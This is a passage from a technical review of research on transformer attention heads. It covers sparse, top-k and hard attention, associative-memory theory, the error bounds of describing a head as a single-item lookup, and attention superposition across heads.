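The two results conflict sharply if we compare the share of the context each head may use, since 16 of 32,768 tokens is only 0.05%. They are easier to reconcile if we compare the number of tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' 1% condition, heads had fewer than 16 tokens at almost three quarters of the query positions, and four or fewer at a fifth of them. If a model needs roughly 10 or 20 tokens per head regardless of context length, we would expect both results. But the models also differ in size, so this explanation is only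 a guess.

The test on essays may also have been easier. Chen and colleagues appear to have measured perplexity on the text that the models generated, and a model that starts repeating itself can get a very good score on its own output. If the limit applied only during generation, the vectors for the 32,768 input tokens would contain information that earlier layers had gathered with full attention. Models can also predict many words from the few words before them, so a good average score doesn't show that the heads can still find one fact far back in the text.

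Cutting about half the tokens can hurt larger models on other tests, so the 0.13% figure for Wikipedia text doesn't hold for every task. Zhu and colleagues kept only tokens with above-average scores, about half of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, this raised perplexity by 6.7% in Qwen2.5-72B and 11.6% in Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's accuracy on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun or a blank refers to, fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. Accuracy on an easy science exam rose slightly in both models.

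### Rough weights do less harm than missing tokens

The same unchanged models can still work with quite inaccurate weights, provided that every token keeps some weight. Zhu and colleagues rounded each weight to the top weight divided by a power of two, then rescaled the row. Before rescaling, this can make a weight up to 41% too high or 29% too low. Perplexity rose by less than 1% in nine of ten models and by 1.5% in Llama 3.1 70B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose by about 0.3%, less than it did when three quarters of the tokens were deleted.

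Making the weights equal hurt predictions more. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a time, Zhu and colleagues kept only the tokens with above-average scores, then compared softmax weights with equal weights. Equal weights gave worse predictions in all 28 layers, so the heads don't just select a group of tokens and average them. However, equal weights over hundreds of tokens also remove nearly all the weight from the first token, so the experiment can't show how much the unequal weights on ordinary words matter.

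Another test changed how sharp attention was, without deleting anything, by multiplying all the scores by a constant. A constant above one sharpens attention, and a constant below one flattens it. The two changes were matched to alter the weights by the same amount on average. Flattening did more harm than sharpening in seven of the ten models, sharpening did more harm in two (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-72B), and the last showed no clear difference. When the changes were ten times as large, flattening did more harm in eight models and the other two showed no clear difference. A shift towards all-or-nothing attention therefore harms most of these models less than an equal shift towards an even split.

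### One token per head

The term "hard attention" can be misleading. In *AxFormer*, Nagarajan, Sen and colleagues (2020) replaced soft attention with "hard attention" in already trained BERT-type models. They illustrate it with a head that puts all its weight from "he" on "John", but their method keeps the 30 highest-scoring tokens. Using it in all layers, especially the deeper ones, lowered accuracy, though they don't report by how much. They therefore changed one layer at a time and kept the change only if it reduced errors on held-out examples and helped with more than half of them.

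The full method raised BERT's average score on ten language tasks from 78.9 to 80.6 without retraining. It also removes heads and other parts that hurt performance, so the gain can't be credited to sparser attention. Many of the test sentences are short, and a limit of 30 tokens has no effect on an input of 30 tokens or fewer.

*Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tests a limit of one token per head in a translation model. To make translation faster, each head fetches one value instead of averaging many. The model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Decoder heads attend either to the source or to the words written so far.

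They first imposed the limit on an already trained English-to-German translation model, then trained new models under it. During this training, each head picked one token at random, with probabilities equal to its attention weights, and copied only that token's value. Picking a token isn't smooth, so they computed the gradients as if the head had used its ordinary weights. After training, the head always took the highest-scoring token. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

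| Heads limited to one token | Trained under the limit? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 27.55 |
| Decoder heads in a finished model | No | 1.21 points lower |
| Decoder heads that attend to the source | Yes | 27.59 |
| All decoder heads | Yes | 27.73 |
| All encoder and decoder heads | Yes | 26.60 |

Imposing the limit after training lowered the model's score by 1.21 points, or about 4%, but training under the limit eliminated the drop. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 12 translation directions between English and six other languages and found no significant differences. The largest drop was 0.26 points.

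The finished model relied on some of the attention weight outside its top tokens, since deleting that weight made its translations worse. But the task didn't require that weight in the decoder, because a model trained without it translated just as well. The retrained model's success therefore doesn't show that the original decoder heads already picked one token each.

Some of the 1.21-point loss in the finished model may not come from missing information. Deleting tokens and rescaling the rest changes the direction and size of a head's output, and the later layers were trained to work with the original output. A small loss after deletion is therefore easier to interpret than a large one, because it shows that the model barely used the deleted attention weights on that text.

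Limiting the encoder's heads as well, however, lowered the score by almost a point even with training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoder may need to attend to more tokens, or that their training method may work less well there because the encoder gets less direct feedback. If the first explanation is right, the task itself requires some heads to spread out their attention.

A limit of one token per head is less severe than it sounds, because each head in a layer can read a different token. The limit may also suit translation well, since the sentences are short and a translated word often corresponds to one word in the source. A language model processes longer texts and attends strongly to the first token, so a fair test would let each head keep that token and one other.

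### Retraining with a penalty on every link

Draye and colleagues went further and retrained language models to use as few links between tokens as possible. To remove even the tiny weights, they gave every pair of tokens a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$o_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \Pr(g_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

A closed gate removes its token's contribution, and the head doesn't rescale the remaining softmax weights. If all its gates are closed, the head outputs nothing, so it can be inactive without attending to the first token.

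Training minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the prediction loss stays below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i,j} \Pr(g_{ij}=1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

The sum covers all layers. An automatically adjusted multiplier balances the two goals. It increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below the target and reduces that pressure when the loss rises above the target. Draye and colleagues also trained the new model to match the original model's predictions, which made training more stable.

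They retrained all of GPT-2's parameters on texts of 64 tokens. For OLMo 7B, they trained only a small set of added parameters, on texts of 512 tokens. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss after | Links left open | Increase in perplexity | Open links per head and query position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 2% | 0.07 |
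| OLMo 7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 4% | 1.1 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The numbers of open links are calculated on the assumption that the percentages refer only to visible pairs of tokens. If the percentages also include masked pairs, the numbers double.

In GPT-2, an average of 0.07 open links means that a head can have an open link at no more than 7% of query positions. It is completely off at 93% or more of them (86% or more with the other way of counting). This is a stronger form of on-off switching than an ordinary softmax allows, but the average doesn't show whether a head that is on uses one token or several. In OLMo, an average of 1.1 could come from heads that each use about one token, or from a few heads that use dozens while the rest are off.

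The small model that adds two-digit numbers, mentioned earlier, had spread-out attention. In a version trained with the penalty, the first-layer head attended to the two digits it had to add, and the second-layer head attended to the carried digit only when there was one.

The penalty also made it easier to trace which parts of a model produce a given answer. For each task, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, this set contained 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Over all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

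The task circuits have fewer links partly because the models had so few left overall. But the total number of links fell by a factor of about 230 in OLMo and 450 in GPT-2, more than in any of the task circuits. Training therefore seems to have preserved a larger share of the links these tasks rely on than of links overall.

Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Their results support this well for the task, since a retrained model predicts text almost as well with less than half a percent of its links. The evidence is weaker for the original models, because the drop from 61 heads to 9 suggests that retraining reorganised the computation instead of only removing parts that did nothing. They chose gradual training because, they report, directly keeping only the top few tokens in a finished model breaks its performance.

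### Models that select tokens by design

A model can also learn with a limit from the start. In *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention*, Gupta, Dar and colleagues (2021) had each query position keep only its $k$ highest-scoring tokens, mainly to save memory. They report that models trained this way did as well as ordinary ones on a set of long-input tasks and in language modelling. In the MultiMax experiments, Zhou and colleagues found much the same for a decoder with 156 million parameters, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text was 29.1 with top-$k$ attention and 29.4 with softmax.

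The paper on top-$k$ attention also reports that a trained question-answering model works without retraining when its feed-forward layers use less than 1% of their keys. Feed-forward layers can be written in terms of queries, keys and values, but they process each token separately, so this result is not evidence about attention heads.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses sparse attention in a large language model. As Draye and colleagues describe it, this method also picks the $k$ most relevant tokens for each query position. The success of such models shows that full attention isn't necessary for good performance, but they are trained differently from models with full attention, so it doesn't tell us how heads in those models divide their weight.

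Converting an already trained model gives a closer comparison. *Full Attention Strikes Back*, the study of retrieval heads in two Qwen3 models, makes ordinary models sparse with little extra training. Zhou and colleagues treat 15% of the heads as retrieval heads. The other 85% can attend only to the most recent 8,192 tokens and the first four, which keep the attention sink available.

The retrieval heads still attend to all tokens while the model processes its input. When the model generates text, a lightweight selector compresses each query and key to 16 numbers and picks which tokens these heads attend to.

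Training has two stages. The first changes only the selectors, so that their weights resemble the head's own. The second trains the sparse model for about 600 steps to reproduce the original model's most likely next tokens. That is more than the hundred-step limit given in the paper's title, but still very short compared with training a model from scratch. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy on long-context and reasoning tests as nearly lossless.

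RazorAttn, one of the methods they compare it with, also distinguishes retrieval heads from the rest but doesn't retrain the model. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, its average score was 53.0, compared with 53.8 for full attention. This is good evidence that most heads in the unchanged model make little use of distant tokens on these tasks. But the score fell much further, from 38.3 to 29.2, on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages.

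A version of the new method that always keeps 4,096 tokens performed poorly on a set of synthetic retrieval tasks with inputs of 64,000 tokens, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the attention weight it left out. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that 16 tokens were enough to keep perplexity steady in a context of 32,000 tokens. The two studies used different models and methods, but they also tested different tasks, and a limit that is harmless for continuing an essay can be far too strict for finding several facts in a long document.

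If a model still works when each head may use thousands of tokens, that is little evidence of how a head divides its attention, and the same is true of the coverage figures for long contexts. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the adaptive method keeps 8,504 of 35,483 tokens, nearly a quarter of the context. To find out whether a head needs one of these tokens or all of them, researchers would have to keep lowering the limit for one head at a time, exempting the first token, and test the model on tasks that depend on what that head retrieves.

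## When can attention be modelled as retrieving one item?

Interpretability researchers often describe a head by the item it retrieves, such as a name or the previous token. This description leaves out the weight on all other tokens, and a short calculation gives the largest error this can cause. Theories that treat attention as an associative memory, and theories that replace the softmax with hard attention, help determine when the error is small or harmless.

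### The error of a single-item lookup

Describing a head by its top token amounts to deleting all the others, so the earlier formula for deleted tokens applies. If the top token has weight $p$ and value $v_{\text{top}}$, and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, the head's output $o$ satisfies

$$o - v_{\text{top}} = (1-p)\,(\bar v_{\text{rest}} - v_{\text{top}}), \qquad \|o - v_{\text{top}}\| \le 2(1-p)M$$

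where $M$ is the length of the longest value vector. An average can't be longer than its longest member, so the two vectors in the bracket are at most $2M$ apart. At a weight of 0.9, the output is within $0.2M$ of the top token's value. At 0.5, the error can reach $M$, which may be as long as the value itself. That happens if the other half of the weight is on a token with exactly the opposite value, because the two then cancel out.

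Real errors are usually smaller than this limit. The table assumes that all values have length 1 and that every pair has a cosine of about 0.2, the average for ordinary tokens' values in Llama 3.1 8B. It covers the case where the rest of the weight is on one other token and the case where it is spread evenly over very many tokens.

| Top weight | Rest of the weight | Largest possible error | Error in this example | Cosine between output and top value |
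|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One rival | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | Very many tokens | 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | One rival | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | Very many tokens | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Whether a head can be modelled as retrieving one item depends on both its largest attention weight and how the remaining weight is distributed. At a largest weight of 0.9, the single-item description works well whether the rest is spread over many tokens or concentrated on one. At 0.5, if the other half is spread over many tokens, their values largely cancel out and leave only the direction they share, so the output still resembles the top token's value. If the other half is concentrated on one token, that token adds its own content to the output.

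The token with the most attention weight may also not be the one that affects the output most. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in ordinary tokens' contributions, according to *Contribution Weights*. Multiplying each weight by how well the token's value aligned with the output raised this to 83%.

### Retrieval at low volume

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on an attention sink whose value is close to zero, and 0.3 on one word. The output is about 0.3 times the word's value. It points in almost the same direction as that value, so the head has retrieved one item, scaled down.

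To separate volume from selection, let $s$ be the weight on the sink and $q$ the top ordinary token's share of the remaining weight. If the sink's value is zero,

$$o = (1-s)\,\big[\,q\,v_{\text{top}} + (1-q)\,\bar v_{\text{rest}}\,\big]$$

The expression in the square brackets is an ordinary lookup with top weight $q$, so it differs from $v_{\text{top}}$ by at most $2(1-q)M$. The sink only scales this expression. A head with 0.70 on the sink, 0.27 on one word and 0.03 elsewhere has $q = 0.9$, so it is closer to retrieving one item than a head that splits its weight 60 to 40 between two words. Ranking the two heads by their raw weights on ordinary tokens would reverse the order, because 0.27 is less than 0.60.

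The magnitude of the retrieved item's output still matters, because each head adds its output to a vector that also contains the outputs of many other heads. An item with a small output has less influence on the result.

Sink values are small but not zero, and in Llama 3.1 8B they tend to point slightly away from other tokens' values. Suppose a head attends only to one word and the sink, the word's value has length 1, the sink's has length 0.3, and the cosine between them is −0.2. With 0.3 of the weight on the sink, the output has a cosine of 0.99 with the word's value. This falls to 0.78 with 0.7 of the weight on the sink, and to 0.17 with 0.9. A quiet head's output can therefore consist mostly of the sink's value, even though only one word supplies information.

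If the sink's value is $v_1$ and the word's value is $v$, the output can also be written as

$$o = v_1 + (1-s)(v - v_1)$$

If $v_1$ is nearly the same in every text, as the evidence on Llama suggests, it acts as a constant offset. The head then still delivers one item, the difference between the word's value and the sink's, scaled by $1-s$. An analyst can account for the opposing sink by subtracting its value before asking what the head retrieved. Ignoring the sink would be a mistake, because the model's predictions worsen when researchers shrink the sink's value.

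### Attention as an associative memory

An associative memory stores a set of patterns and, given an incomplete or noisy version of one, returns the original. Ramsauer and colleagues designed one whose update rule has the same form as softmax attention:

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T \xi)$$

The columns of $X$ are the $N$ stored patterns, $\xi$ is the query, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the memory distinguishes between patterns. In a transformer, the patterns are the keys and $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. Repeating the update always lowers a quantity called the energy until it settles. An attention head performs the update only once, so one update has to be enough to retrieve a pattern.

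Whether one step is enough depends on how different the patterns are. The separation of pattern $x_i$ is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern:

$$\Delta_i = x_i \cdot x_i - \max_{j \ne i}\, x_i \cdot x_j$$

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that after one update

$$\|\xi^{\text{new}} - x_i\| \le 2(N-1)M\, e^{-\beta(\Delta_i - 2rM)}$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern. The distance $r$ is how far the query is from $x_i$, or how far the point where repeated updates settle is from $x_i$, whichever is larger. This is the single-item bound again. If the top score has a margin of at least $g$ over each of $N-1$ rivals, the weight outside the top token is at most $(N-1)e^{-g}$. The theorem replaces $g$ with a margin that the separation guarantees, reduced to allow for an imperfect query.

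Suppose we want to retrieve one of 1,000 patterns of length 12, with $\beta = 1/8$, and the other 999 are perpendicular to it. Its separation is 144, and a perfect query retrieves it with an error of at most 0.00003 times its length. If the query is 3 units away, this limit rises to about a quarter of the length. At 4 units, it exceeds $2M$ and guarantees nothing. With patterns of length 8, the limit is 0.67 times the length even for a perfect query. "Exponentially small" therefore describes the error well only when the keys are long and distinct and the query closely matches one of them.

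The number of patterns that such a memory can store grows exponentially with their dimension, but the guaranteed number can still be small. For random patterns, the formula from Ramsauer and colleagues guarantees room for only about 7 patterns in their example with 20 dimensions and 11 in their example with 75. These are lower limits, so actual capacity may be much higher.

The theory distinguishes three regimes. If the closest pattern is well separated from the rest, the memory returns approximately that pattern. If several similar patterns are well separated from all the others, it returns something close to their average. If no pattern stands out, it returns roughly the average of all of them. For example, if one token has a score of 10 and a hundred others have a score of 0, the first gets 0.995 of the weight. If three tokens score 10 against the same hundred, each of the three gets about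 a third. If all the scores are nearly equal, every token gets about 0.01.

Associative memory is therefore a better general model of a head than single-item lookup, because it allows for both selection and averaging. It also explains why a head can ignore irrelevant tokens completely and still blend the relevant ones. Ramsauer and colleagues used these regimes to interpret the four classes of BERT heads, but a single head can be in different regimes at different query positions. For example, the Qwen3 retrieval head that needed two tokens for one query and about 8,000 for another moved between regimes.

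The analogy is incomplete, though, because the theorem concerns how accurately the memory recovers a key, whereas a head outputs values. Ramsauer and colleagues' general formula derives each value from the corresponding key, but an ordinary transformer computes keys and values separately from the token's vector. Tokens with almost identical keys can therefore have unrelated values. The average of those values may not resemble any of them, even though in the memory theory it would count as an average over similar items.

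### What theorists prove with hard attention

According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), researchers turned to hard attention because the exponentials in softmax attention make it difficult to analyse. The two versions of hard attention are usually called unique-hard attention, which breaks ties by position, and average-hard attention, which splits the weight among tied tokens. Average-hard attention is also called "saturated attention", and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that different researchers have called each version just "hard attention". The two differ in power, so it matters which one a theorem is about.

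Transformers with unique-hard attention and no information about position except masking recognise exactly the star-free regular languages. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this class as rather restricted. It includes some recall tasks but not the odd-or-even task mentioned earlier.

More position information helps only up to a point. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) summarises the known limits in terms of circuits. A circuit of AND and OR gates, with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates, can recognise anything a unique-hard transformer can. Such circuits can't take a majority vote over arbitrarily many inputs. The corresponding circuits for average-hard attention also include gates that take majority votes.

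A head that gives every token the same score can compute the proportion of ones in a string by averaging a value of 1 for each one and 0 for each zero. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that a transformer gains this power if some heads pick one token and others average over all of them, so ties among only some of the tokens aren't needed. A model in which every head retrieves exactly one item therefore leaves out an ability that averaging heads provide.

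### When softmax can imitate hard attention

A proof about hard attention may not apply to softmax attention. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that changing one of a softmax transformer's $n$ input symbols changes any of its outputs by at most a constant times $1/n$. The proof assumes that the parameters and position vectors are bounded, and that the operations on individual tokens can amplify small differences only by a bounded factor. With average-hard attention, changing one symbol can change an output by a fixed amount, however long the input is.

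Researchers have built a softmax transformer that determines whether a string has an odd number of ones, but the gap between its outputs for "yes" and "no" shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. A later layer that needs clearly different inputs for the two answers couldn't use these outputs.

One solution is to sharpen the scores. Yang and colleagues prove that softmax can approximate any average-hard transformer if the temperature is somewhat lower than the gap between the top score and the next distinct score. In published constructions, this gap typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ or a higher power of it, so the scores must grow as a power of $n$, far faster than the logarithmic scaling that has worked in language models.

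Softmax can approximate retrieving one item more easily if the scores fall steadily with distance from the target. If each step away from the target lowers the score by at least $\gamma$, the error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, however long the text is. A drop of 2.2 per step gives the target at least 0.80 of the weight. If 1,000 other tokens all scored 2.2 below the target, it would get only 0.009. BLOOM's position method produces scores that fall steadily with distance, but in a model with 16 heads per layer, the steepest penalty is only about 0.71 per position. With that penalty alone, the nearest token would get about half the weight.

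Breaking ties requires scaling up the scores much more. To imitate unique-hard attention, Yang and colleagues add a small position-dependent bonus to the scores, then scale up all the scores until one of the tied tokens gets most of the weight. One of their constructions uses a multiplier of $2\gamma n$. To give the rightmost of several tied tokens 0.80 of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, the multiplier is 4,400. Average-hard attention is therefore the more natural idealisation of a softmax head with several equally good matches.

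The next layer can also correct small errors. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses this in a construction that simulates a finite-state machine. For 5 states and 100 steps, a score gap of about 9 keeps the error in the head's output below one eighth, and the feed-forward layer then rounds the output to the nearest state. Limited numerical precision can also do the rounding if the scores grow with the logarithm of the context length, as described earlier. One construction in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) relies on this.

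Other proofs hold only for inputs of limited length. Urrutia and colleagues show that average-hard attention can solve their symbolic task with the correct answer always leading by at least 1. The same solution works with softmax only up to a certain input length.

### Why two thirds of the weight can be enough

Hayakawa and Sato prove that the next layer can recover the target's value exactly even when attention is imperfect. This holds if every entry of every value vector is −1, 0 or 1 and the head gives its target more than two thirds of the weight.

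To see why, consider a single entry. If the target's entry is $v$ and its weight is $\rho$, the other tokens can shift the output by at most $1-\rho$ in either direction:

$$\rho v - (1-\rho) \;\le\; o \;\le\; \rho v + (1-\rho)$$

A target entry of 0 gives an output of at most $1-\rho$, and an entry of 1 gives an output of at least $2\rho - 1$. These ranges don't overlap if $2\rho - 1 > 1-\rho$, or $\rho > 2/3$. At a weight of 0.8, a target entry of 0 gives an output between −0.2 and 0.2, while an entry of 1 gives one between 0.6 and 1. A feed-forward layer can then map each range back to the original number. At a weight of 0.6, an output of 0.3 could come from either a 0 or a 1.

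Hayakawa and Sato use this to prove that a five-layer transformer can check whether brackets are correctly nested, with any number of bracket types. In the fourth layer, each closing bracket attends to the nearest opening bracket at the same depth. They treat this attention as hard in the proof, and the lemma shows that softmax attention works equally well once the weight on that bracket is high enough.

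The threshold depends on how many different numbers the values can contain. By the same argument, if neighbouring numbers differ by $d$, the weight must exceed $2/(2+d)$. If the only numbers are −1 and 1, any weight above one half is enough. For five equally spaced numbers from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.8, and for 21 it is about 0.95. If the values can contain any real number, no weight below 1 guarantees exact recovery, although the retrieval bound still limits the error.

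A language model's values are not known to come from such a short list, so the lemma doesn't make two thirds a general test of retrieval. The margin a target needs also grows with context length. To keep two thirds of the weight, its score must be 7.6 higher than those of 1,000 equally scored rivals, or 12.2 higher than those of 100,000. An attention sink also complicates the rounding. If a sink with value 0 gets 0.7 of the weight and a word with value 1 gets 0.3, the output is 0.3. A layer that rounds to the nearest whole number would change this to 0 and remove the word's contribution, which the unrounded output would keep.

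### Computation in superposition works best with sharp attention

The theories of computation in superposition that motivated Linda Linsefors's question depend on a similar separation between matching and non-matching tokens. In a 2024 mathematical framework, a head's attention score counts pairs of features, with one feature in the query token and the other in the token it might attend to. One head can check for a very large number of pairs, roughly proportional to the dimension of its query vectors times the dimension of the residual stream.

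The framework is presented as most plausible when the softmax acts almost as a maximum, so that the head attends only to the tokens with the most matching pairs. Under its assumption that features are rare, the number of matching pairs for any two tokens should nearly always be 0 or 1. Small errors in the scores then matter little, provided every match still scores clearly higher than every non-match.

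Allowing ties, in which a few matching tokens share the weight, requires more accurate scores. Suppose two matches have scores close to 1 and a thousand other tokens have scores of 0. For the matches to get 0.9 of the weight together, the head has to multiply the scores by about 8.4. An error that puts one match 0.1 ahead of the other before this scaling then splits their share 70 to 30, and an error of 0.3 splits it 93 to 7. A head that is sharp enough to exclude irrelevant tokens can therefore turn noise into an apparent preference for one match.

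In Gemma 2B, the average score range on one code file was 5.7 points, which is smaller than this example requires. If that is typical, many heads don't separate matches from non-matches as cleanly as the framework assumes, though the heads with the widest ranges could do so.

### A retrieval unit can span several heads

The analysis so far has assumed that a head is the right unit to study. But if a model spreads one operation over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, no single head's attention pattern has to match the operation. Two heads that each split their weight between tokens can together retrieve one item. For example, suppose one head gives tokens X and Y weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A feature that depends on twice the first head's weights minus the second's gets 1.0 from X and nothing from Y.

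In *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic update from April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in an 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. The replacement detects features at each token, moves them to other tokens and uses them to reproduce the original layer's output. Each feature has its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns.

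They compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and attended between apparently unrelated tokens much more often. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Part of the gap is unsurprising, because the unrestricted version can use one head whenever that works best and can also subtract one head's pattern from another's. But a difference of two to four times is large, and the restricted features' odd attention patterns support the idea that many operations don't belong to a single head. Some operations may also span several layers. Describing the values in layers 4 and 10 together required about half as many active features as describing each layer separately.

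In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results. They replaced each attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B with thousands of small units that can each write in only one direction. In Pythia, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 units active at a time. About a quarter of the units corresponded to more than one original head. For example, one unit that predicts repetitions of "you" was split almost equally between two induction heads in the same layer.

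If a quarter of the units span several heads, most units may still belong largely to one head. Studying single heads is therefore often reasonable, especially for induction. Jermyn et al. found that induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. But one head can contribute to many units, so its attention pattern may reflect several operations at once. He et al. warn that a single head's pattern can mislead for this reason.

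A unit that attends to one token doesn't necessarily retrieve everything about it. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, and the model identifies it by combining the partial information from each unit.

### Why did the head choose that token?

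Even when a head clearly retrieves one item, its attention weights don't explain why it attends to that item. Jermyn and colleagues describe this as the main remaining problem in understanding attention. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, a head may simply copy the letter of the correct option, but this doesn't explain how the model decided which option to attend to.

Query-key attribution addresses this by breaking down an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the query token's vector is a sum of features $f_a$ with strengths $x_a$, and the other token's vector is a sum of features $g_b$ with strengths $y_b$, then

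$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a,b} x_a\,y_b\; f_a^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, g_b$$

He and colleagues found a clear example in the unit that predicts "you". At the query token, the unit responds to the current word, such as "thank" or "with". At the other token, it responds to "you" if that same word came just before "you".

Attention weights depend on how scores compare, so a high score alone doesn't explain a high weight. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers attend more to Mary partly because other heads have lowered the score for John. An analyst who attributed only Mary's score would miss this. If only two tokens compete, the analyst can subtract one score from the other and find the feature pairs responsible for the difference. But if thousands of tokens share the remaining weight, each of their scores affects the result, and there may be no short explanation.

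Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn feature pairs directly from heads' attention patterns. The simplest version, in which each feature is a single direction, couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features. In almost every variant they tried, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features were available. Some were easy to interpret, such as induction on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K. They suspected that the method was too restrictive for other kinds of attention, and moved on to multidimensional features.
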